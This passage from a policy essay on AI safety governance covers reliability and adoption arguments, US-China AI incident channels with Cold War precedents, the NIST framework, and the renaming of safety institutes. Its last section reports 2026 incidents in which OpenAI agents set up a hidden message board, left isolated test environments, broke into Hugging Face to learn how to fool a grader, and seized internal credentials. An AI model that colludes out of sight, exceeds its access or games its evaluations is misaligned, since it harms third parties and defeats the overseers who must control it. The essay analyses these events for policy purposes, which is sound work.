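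Greater reliability can also increase total risk if people respond by using a system more. If an autonomous weapon has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident on each mission and flies 100 missions, the expected number of accidents is 0.1. Better engineering might halve the risk per mission. If the army then trusts the weapon enough to fly 300 missions, the expected number rises to 0.15.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method, has defended it by arguing that companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful, and that researchers learned something about alignment in the meantime. The first point is plausible, though it applies to almost any contribution to a race. In the weapon example, using the weapon on more missions might also save soldiers' lives or replace a cruder weapon that kills more civilians. Whether reliability research makes the world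 safer therefore depends on what people do with the extra reliability, which people cannot learn by testing the system.

### Good enough to buy

The adoption argument relies on buyers to demand safety, but they can demand it only for faults they notice. If a system works well except for a catastrophic failure once in 10,000 missions, a commander who uses it 100 times has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing that failure, and will reasonably report that the system is excellent. The commission warned about systems that "routinely" fail or are known to be unpredictable. Buyers will push a developer to fix those faults long before they complain about a rare disaster.

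Misalignment can be even harder for a buyer to notice. A system that pursues its own goals may do its assigned work very well as long as doing so serves those goals. It would pass its trials and earn its operators' trust, and the armed forces might adopt it sooner than a clumsier but harmless rival. That trust would increase the danger, because people watch a system less closely once they rely on it.

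The June memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A misaligned system could meet that definition for years. The White House also requires steerability, which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. That requirement comes much closer to addressing misalignment, but nobody yet has a dependable way to check from outside which objectives a model has acquired.

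Investors, at least, will put money into a technology they have been told may be dangerous. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's customers presumably buy Claude because it does their work well, and the warning gives them little reason to stop.

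The best reply is that the adoption argument can help fund research that would be hard to fund on other grounds. The Action Plan supported work on control and interpretability because the government wanted AI it could use in defence, and the same work could help to detect a model that hides its aims. The accord likewise calls for auditors to check whether each company's monitoring works as intended. To check properly whether it would catch misalignment, an auditor would have to try to defeat the monitoring, for instance with a model trained to conceal what it is doing. That would cost more than reviewing the company's records, and the accord lets the company choose its auditor.

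## Accident risk as common ground between the United States and China

The adoption argument presents safety as a way to beat a rival, but advisers have also used accident risk as a subject that rivals can discuss with each other. The United States and China distrust each other's aims, and neither will readily limit how capable its AI becomes. But both would lose from a war that began with a software fault, so they may be able to agree on ways to prevent such a war.

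### Why rivals might cooperate on accidents

An agreement on accidents may be easier to keep than a limit on capability, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose both countries promise to stop short of some military AI capability. If both keep the promise, each saves money worth 3 points a year. If one secretly cheats, it gains a lead worth 10 points and the other loses 10.

Suppose they set up a channel for reporting AI accidents instead. Each side would lose 100 points in an accidental clash, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year, so each side's expected loss is 5 points a year. Running the channel uses up 1 point a year for each side and cuts the chance of a clash to 2 per cent, but only if both sides use it.

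| | Both keep the deal | Only the US keeps it | Neither keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | US +3, China +3 | US −10, China +10 | US 0, China 0 |
| Accident channel | US −3, China −3 | US −6, China −5 | US −5, China −5 |

Each country does better by cheating on the capability limit if the other respects it, so the limit will probably collapse unless each can catch the other cheating. If the US uses the channel, China loses 3 points by cooperating and 5 by neglecting it, so it has no reason to neglect it. Neither country needs to trust the other's wider aims, but each needs to expect an answer when it calls, because a channel that only one side staffs costs money without preventing anything.

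### Cold War agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union made several deals of this sort. In a September 1971 agreement, each promised to guard its nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use. Each had to tell the other immediately about alarming signals on its missile-warning systems and about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. Each also had to give notice of any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory towards the other. If one of its nuclear weapons was in an accident, a country had to try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it.

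It is hard to say how well the agreement worked, since no accidental detonation ever tested it. It did not make the two governments candid. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 was arguably the kind of event the agreement covered, but Moscow apparently told Washington nothing, and the story came out only in the 1990s.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a much more frequent problem. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and sometimes bumping each other, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their manoeuvres and not stage mock attacks on its ships. Naval officers from the two countries met privately every year to review incidents. By one often-quoted count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s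 to about 40. But the rules could not prevent a collision that a government wanted. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters the Soviet Union claimed.

The 1972 agreement put no limit on the size or weapons of either fleet, but two other treaties from that spring did limit weapons. The ban on biological weapons provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Pathogens escaped from its weapons laboratories several times, according to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on how competing states have risked catastrophe. The limits on missile defences, which each side could check by satellite, mostly held. So rivals can sometimes limit capability as well, if each can check the other's weapons.

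Sharing safety technology was more contentious than sharing warnings. After President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, American officials had reason to want Soviet warheads locked too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans. But sharing the details might have revealed how American warheads worked, and a rival that trusts its weapons more may deploy them closer to the front. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American controls in a public speech, which gave the Soviets the idea but not the engineering details.

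Later requests went less smoothly. In the early 1990s China asked for help in developing its own locks, and the Clinton administration refused because it thought helping would reveal too much about weapon design. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan secure its arsenal, but Pakistani officials worried that American devices inside their warheads might contain a hidden off switch.

### Proposals for AI

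In 2019 Imbrie and Kania, both then at CSET, evaluated measures on AI safety and security that the great powers might find feasible and mutually useful. A related CSET commentary noted that militaries tend to make worst-case assumptions about each other, and suggested adding AI to existing American talks with China and Russia on cyber security, nuclear weapons and strategic stability. It also expressed hope that discussions of TEVV (the testing work described earlier) could eventually include the militaries. Testing is a promising subject because every military wants its weapons to work and can explain how it checks for false alarms without giving up any weapons.

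Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave a more detailed list of measures in a 2021 paper for CNAS and weighed the advantages and drawbacks of each. Horowitz later handled the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive. The paper's best-known idea is an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement. When two crewed warships come too close, the captains can talk by radio and use their judgement, but crewless ships will act as they are programmed to, and neither government knows how the other's ship will react. An agreement could set rules for how such machines behave near each other, and governments could announce in advance how theirs respond to an approach or a warning shot.

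Horowitz and Scharre also considered marking autonomous vehicles so that others could recognise them, keeping them out of some areas, and developing common standards for testing military AI. They discussed commitments by states to keep nuclear launch decisions under strict human control and not to put nuclear weapons on crewless aircraft or submarines, which could get lost or misread an order with nobody on board to notice.

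Few people had worked on these ideas in depth. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study the incidents agreement. One participant thought people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before.

### What the two governments have agreed

According to a Fudan University history of the dialogue, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. White House and State Department technology officials led the American team, while the Chinese foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings calls the meeting a "mismatch" between technical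 experts and political officials.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done. The meeting produced no joint statement.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society describes this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI before the new round of talks in 2026. It is quite narrow and does not mention the warning systems a president relies on to know whether an attack is under way, or conventional weapons that might provoke one. In Arnold and Toner's missile-defence scenario, people controlled every nuclear weapon, but one side still retaliated against an attack that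 had never happened.

The Geneva talks did not continue under the Trump administration. Somebody involved in the handover urged the incoming team to continue them but found it uninterested, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The new administration was also wary of wider agreements. In February 2025 it declined to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, which China signed, and that September it told the United Nations that it rejected centralised global governance of AI. In February 2026 neither country joined the 35 governments that endorsed a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

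Attitudes changed that spring, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that was much better at hacking computers. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that shared alarm about the model led officials to explore an emergency channel before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. During the visit, the two presidents agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

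Expectations for the first meeting were low. One consultant, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. When they met in New York in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

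China accepted within a week. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with a round due in November. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua calls it artificial intelligence throughout *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, although Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found that the Chinese statement gave little detail. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The 1971 agreement, by contrast, listed the events that required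 a message.

Trump did not want to go further than the channel. He said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent was more ambitious, saying on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

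Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In one version, people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A Patriot battery firing in automatic mode would break the first rule, but probably not the second.

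In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described but much vaguer, and the account does not mention any military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

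### Chinese warnings about losing control

Xi's phrase suggests that Chinese leaders worry about more than accidents in the ordinary sense. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in September 2024, is more explicit. It lists the risk that AI could become uncontrollable in future, for instance by acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and trying to seize control from people.

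The framework is non-binding guidance, and the Communist Party has other reasons to want AI under control, including keeping its hold on information. But an official body issued it, so a Chinese negotiator can more safely raise the subject of a system that resists its operators. At least some people in Beijing are willing to discuss this, which weakens one common argument for describing AI danger to governments only as accident risk, that the alternative sounds like science fiction.

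### Objections to the argument

Sharing safety methods can help a rival. If the US Army told China that American drones miss missile launchers in snow, China could hide its launchers there. The two sides could reduce this danger by sharing procedures without results. For instance, American testers could recommend trials with an aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment switched off without saying how the Patriot had performed in them. Safety is harder to separate from capability in general-purpose models, because a good test of whether an agent can be trusted with a week's work also shows its developer what to improve.

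Test results and promises of human control are also hard to verify. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a person approved a drone's attack, and engineers can change a weapon's software the day after it passes a test. Lawfare argues that stability depends on telling accidental from intentional escalation, and that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

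The best answer is to choose rules that need little verification. A captain in 1972 could see for himself whether a Soviet destroyer had cut across his bow. Rules for crewless ships could work the same way, because a ship that rams another has broken them whatever its software was supposed to do. The Shenzhen pledge is much harder to check, since a weapon with a person in charge can look like one without. It may still be worth having if it gives cautious officers on each side something to cite, but neither military could safely rely on it.

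China's armed forces have long been wary of transparency. They have less reason than the Americans to reveal how their systems work, since an opponent who is unsure how they work may be more careful. Beijing has also withdrawn military contacts when angry. It cancelled several in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

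American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared rules for close encounters to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. On this view, American ships should not be near China's coast, and fear of a collision helps keep them away. The objection is rational. With the invented numbers in the table, China would be better off without the channel if that fear were worth more than 2 points a year to it.

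China accepted the AI channel anyway, perhaps because an AI incident could begin in a laboratory in either country and has no obvious connection with Taiwan. Starting the talks without the generals may also have made agreement easier. The Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), placed the September discussion within the trade consultations, and Bessent's department handles sanctions and taxes. In a crisis, however, a message would have to reach a commander within minutes. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments should get used to talking before they have to use the channel in an emergency.

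The deepest objection is that competition causes much of the haste, a structural risk that an accident channel does not address. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent maintained that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicts that the chip rules will strain the relationship. A government that feels safer with a channel might also take more risks. In the example, if both sides responded by fielding faster weapons and the risk of a clash rose from 2 per cent to more than 4, they would be worse off than without a channel.

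Supporters can fairly reply that the Incidents at Sea Agreement made sailors safer throughout a long arms race, even though it didn't slow that race. The navies kept talking during the early 1980s, when relations were very bad. A similar agreement for crewless ships would be valuable even if it did not slow the race to build better AI models.

An incident channel is less dependable when the incident involves an AI agent with aims of its own. The 1971 agreement assumed that each country knew which weapons were its own and could try to disable one that went wrong. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could warn Beijing only if the developer had noticed. In July, Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI realised they were its own. Copies of the escaped agent might also be running on rented computers in a third country,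 where neither government could quickly shut them down.

Beijing would also have to believe the message, and a government that had attacked deliberately could also claim that its software acted without orders. Washington could make the claim more credible by handing over the agent's logs and helping to remove it, but those logs might show how the agent got in and what else it could do. Officials would probably have to decide within hours whether to risk exposing an American hacking capability to persuade China that nobody had meant to use it.

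## How AI safety became part of trustworthy and responsible AI

The US government can warn China about an escaped AI agent only if some US office is looking for one. In most governments, the officials who might do this already work on "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI. These are broad terms for AI that people can rely on and that treats them fairly. The qualities listed under them usually include accuracy, privacy, fairness, the ability to explain a decision, and safety. Catastrophe, if it appears at all, is a small part of safety.

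Some people who worry about catastrophe call this dilution, because the worst danger becomes one item among many and officials then work on the items they can measure. Suppose a ministry has ten people to check seven qualities, and their manager must report progress by spring. A contractor can compare a program's error rates for men and women within a week, but nobody sells a test that shows a model has no hidden aims. The manager will start with the error rates, and hidden aims can go unexamined even if nobody decided they were unimportant.

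In an early case, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in April 2019 with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The guidelines discussed superintelligence and similar worries only in a short paragraph on the longer term and a footnote. The footnote said that many people thought these worries unrealistic, which was a fair report of opinion at the time, when the best language models could barely write a coherent page.

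### What the NIST framework asks for

The most influential American list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI is in the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The table applies its seven characteristics to an invented agent that pays a government agency's invoices.

| Characteristic | A check the agency could run | Would it expose a misaligned agent? |
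|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The agent pays the right amount on 1,000 test invoices | Not if it behaves well in tests |
| Safe | Its errors cannot stop payments to a hospital | Only under the conditions tested |
| Secure and resilient | It ignores instructions hidden in a forged invoice | Probably not, since the threat comes from outside |
| Accountable and transparent | Logs show who approved each payment | Yes, if the agent cannot alter the logs |
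| Explainable and interpretable | It gives a reason for each refusal | Not if the stated reason is false |
| Privacy-enhanced | It opens only the bank records it needs | Perhaps, if it seeks extra access |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Small suppliers wait no longer than large ones | Probably not |

In a passage on priorities, the framework advises that if catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. This is stronger than most of what governments have since asked of AI companies. But the framework does not explain how an agency would recognise a catastrophic risk, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. It refers readers to safety work in fields such as transport and health care for methods.

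Suppose the invoice agent has learned that its managers like fast payment, and has quietly given itself the right to approve its own payments. The framework divides the agency's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", the agency puts somebody in charge and decides how much risk to accept. Under "map", staff write down what the agent is for and what could go wrong. If they don't consider that the agent might change its own permissions, testers in the "measure" stage will have no reason to check for it. The testers should also record any risk they cannot measure, but doing so need not delay the project.

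The "manage" function is more useful. It calls for a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results do not match its intended use, much as the Pentagon's "governable" principle does. So once an auditor noticed the new approval rights, an agency following the framework would know to stop the agent, tell those affected and find out what happened. The framework provides no method for finding an agent that hides what it has done, though it allows an agency to add one.

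NIST had a chance to fill this gap in July 2024, when it published a companion profile for generative AI covering 12 risks, from help with biological weapons to invented facts. The April draft had mentioned misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, under a heading about how people and AI work together. The final definition under that heading kept over-reliance and emotional attachment but dropped misaligned goals and deception. This is what we would expect if the dilution charge were right, although the editors may only have been shortening an unwieldy sentence, and there was less evidence of deception then than there is now.

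### Britain drops "safety" and keeps the work

A specialised institute is one way to counter dilution, because its staff do not have to divide their time among seven qualities. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change" and that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

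He was roughly right about the work on loss of control. The institute removed "safety" from its name, but it continued that work and dropped its work on fairness. That April it published RepliBench, which tests whether an AI agent could do what it would need to do to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and its own model weights. In July it launched a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment. By its own account, it has more than 100 technical staff.

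### Three names for the American institute

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. That month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In March, Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's outside research partners removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a request to reduce "ideological bias".

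In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". NIST (2025) announced that the centre would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, of the advocacy group ARI, took the hopeful view that the change continued the institute's core mission under a new name. This was partly right, since the tests the institute had published with Britain under its old name concentrated on biology, hacking and software development, although they also covered AI research, which matters for loss of control.

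The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the September 2026 order on terminology. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost the same as those in the 2025 list, which the innovation-policy group SSTI reproduced. Evaluators are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not among the examples. The list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in systems made by adversaries, so the centre has an explicit instruction to look for hidden behaviour in a Chinese model but no matching instruction for an American one.

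"Demonstrable" is an awkward test for misalignment, because it is hard to demonstrate anything about a model that conceals its aims. A determined director could still argue that staged experiments have demonstrated deception, and the centre's research blog does discuss agents that cheat on evaluations. But directors have seldom stayed long enough to make that case. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

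The centre is also short of money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

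In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular models performed. It still publishes guidance. NIST lists recent practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. General guidance is useful to a careful developer, but a buyer or legislator can't use it to determine whether a particular model is safe.

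Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear the White House will soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

The two countries' experience suggests a risk of umbrella terms that the dilution charge leaves out, which is that a government hostile to one concern may drop the others grouped with it. In the United States, safety and fairness had shared a label for years, and an administration hostile to one removed both from its instructions. The British government separated them, and its research on loss of control grew. Fairness work lost ground in both countries, and in its 2025 Action Plan the Trump administration also told NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate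 change from the risk framework. These losses are hard to blame on fairness advocates having too large a share of the work.

### Calling all AI "super intelligence"

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. People who feared losing control of AI used it for the extreme case. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, on the grounds that current systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined "artificial intelligence". Politico reported that he wanted to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in, an explanation repeated in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

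The order, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), says that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not law. Agencies do not have to rewrite old documents. The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition includes spam filters, and it describes a system by the objectives people give it, with no term for a system that has acquired other objectives.

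The legal effect is small so far. The law firm Wiley notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that federal law will cover the same technology until Congress changes it, though federal language may diverge from international standards and state laws. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. Until the term is defined, companies will have to use two sets of terms for what are often the same systems (Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*).

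The order makes it harder to brief officials about the extreme case. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, but in the administration's vocabulary that sounds like a ban that would include spam filters. Spelling helps a little, because the order uses two capitalised words and the technology industry usually writes one. But the two sound the same in speech, and the headline of Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, uses the single word for the government's meaning. The same article quotes Alexandr Wang of Meta using it in Bostrom's sense, to warn that people may be unable to control a system a thousand times smarter than they are.

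Some politicians have refused the change. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the new term for models at or near superhuman ability. Federal agencies have mostly complied, though they often use both terms on one page. The order has arguably made a once embarrassing word respectable. Trump said in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care. Still, officials who mean the extreme case now have to spell it out, for instance "AI that surpasses people in every field and that they cannot switch off". That phrase is longer but less ambiguous, and they would be wise to use it anyway.

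### When a safety score measures something else

According to the dilution charge, officials do the work they can measure. In 2024 Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues asked whether the available metrics measured safety at all. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, named the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

The researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the researchers combined each model's results into a single capability score, using the first principal component (the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models). They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

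Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add to 4. The Spearman correlation for *n* models is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was around 0.8 for ETHICS, in which models judge whether actions are wrong, and for TruthfulQA, which measures whether they repeat common misconceptions. On such tests, a developer could report "safer" models every year just by making them more capable. On some other tests, more capable models tended to score as less safe. The correlation was close to −0.9 for WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons and rates models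 as safer the less they know, and about −0.5 for MACHIAVELLI, which records how often a model lies or does harm to win text games.

A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability, because capability and safety often rise together for ordinary failures. A more capable model may give fewer wrong answers about medicines, for example, which makes patients safer. But officials are mistaken when they treat the score as evidence about misalignment. A model that knows which answers people consider ethical will do well on the ETHICS benchmark whether or not it would act accordingly, and a deceptive model would have a strong reason to give the expected answers.

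The models in the study are now far behind the best ones, so its exact figures are out of date. In 2025, some of the same researchers built a better test, called MASK. It records a model's answer to a factual question in a neutral setting to establish what the model believes, then gives it a reason to say something else, for instance by having it speak for a company with something to hide. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's earlier one, so ignorance is not mistaken for dishonesty. Larger models were more accurate about facts but no more honest. Critics who make the dilution charge say officials lack this kind of measurement, though a model that recognised the test could still choose to be honest only while being tested.

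### Did the extreme case take attention from present harms?

Critics of the focus on catastrophe reverse the dilution charge, arguing that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI already harms. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a well-known critique of language models replied that the real problem was what companies were doing now, such as exploiting workers and taking data. When the British government held its summit at Bletchley Park that November, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it a "missed opportunity" that left out the workers and communities most affected.

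The incident records support them to a point. Hoffmann's sample consisted mostly of ordinary failures, bad oversight and deliberate abuse, and the people harmed deserve no lower priority than hypothetical victims. Officials can also reduce these harms today and see whether the remedy worked.

Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says his heart is mostly with AI safety, responds to the field's critics in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He accepts that they would have a strong case if the existential risk were imaginary, but finds that they rarely explain why they think it is. He also separates the value of each field from the question of whether they compete. If the total attention paid to AI's effects on society is fixed, time spent on extinction is taken from bias, but if alarm about extinction draws new people to the whole subject, bias may get more attention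 too.

The little evidence available favours the second possibility. One study that Häggström cites found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in 2023, after the burst of publicity about extinction, though ChatGPT's success could explain much of that. In an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on present harms. Neither study examined government offices, where resources are closer to fixed. An institute with $10 million must choose whether an engineer spends the week on biased outputs or on deceptive agents.

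The choice between working on present harms and working on extreme risks has become less stark since 2023, because AI agents that break into other companies' computers are a present harm. People can now study these break-ins as a small version of the extreme case without settling how likely the extreme case is.

Defenders of broad mandates say the mandates proved useful at this point because governments already employed people who could write the October 2026 guidance on rogue agents. Some indirect evidence supports this. On 14 May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The agenda included a session on misuse and malfunction and a panel, with a speaker from Hugging Face, on who should respond to incidents involving agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting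 report in November under the new terminology. The report covers harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" as well as attacks on AI systems.

The opening slides of *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) complicate the defence. Raunak worked in NIST's information technology laboratory, which has a broad mandate and long experience of cybersecurity. Cihon worked at CAISI, which began as a safety institute because officials had thought the extreme case needed its own staff. They gave an accident planner's reason for preparing, which was that systems might fail and disrupt critical services. That reason got a room full of incident responders to discuss AI agents before most of them had encountered one that broke out.

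## The 2026 agent incidents and the limits of the accident framing

On 12 May 2026, two days before NIST's workshop on AI incidents, an AI agent in training at OpenAI left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and given them no way to communicate. Within two months, agents at the company had built a message board, reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be isolated, and broken into Hugging Face. The break-in became the best documented of several incidents that year in which an AI agent did something serious that nobody had told it to do.

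### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached anyone else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert about the board on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed on 7 July. The managers handling the outage had not realized that the agents were exchanging messages.

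The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, some of which are probably impossible. Each requires an agent to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used it over the following days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

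The agents had little to gain from the attack. They had worked out how to produce the hidden answers within hours. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would examine their records and fail them for cheating. Most joined the attack to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check for cheating, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

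Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. They gained administrator control of a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

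OpenAI paused some training and delayed its next model, Astra. The government response came mostly from officials who deal with breaches of any kind. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. California's emergency office decided that the state's AI law did not require a report.

### A health portal, visa forms, a false tip and a disabled monitor

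In June another OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister calling the incident "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor.

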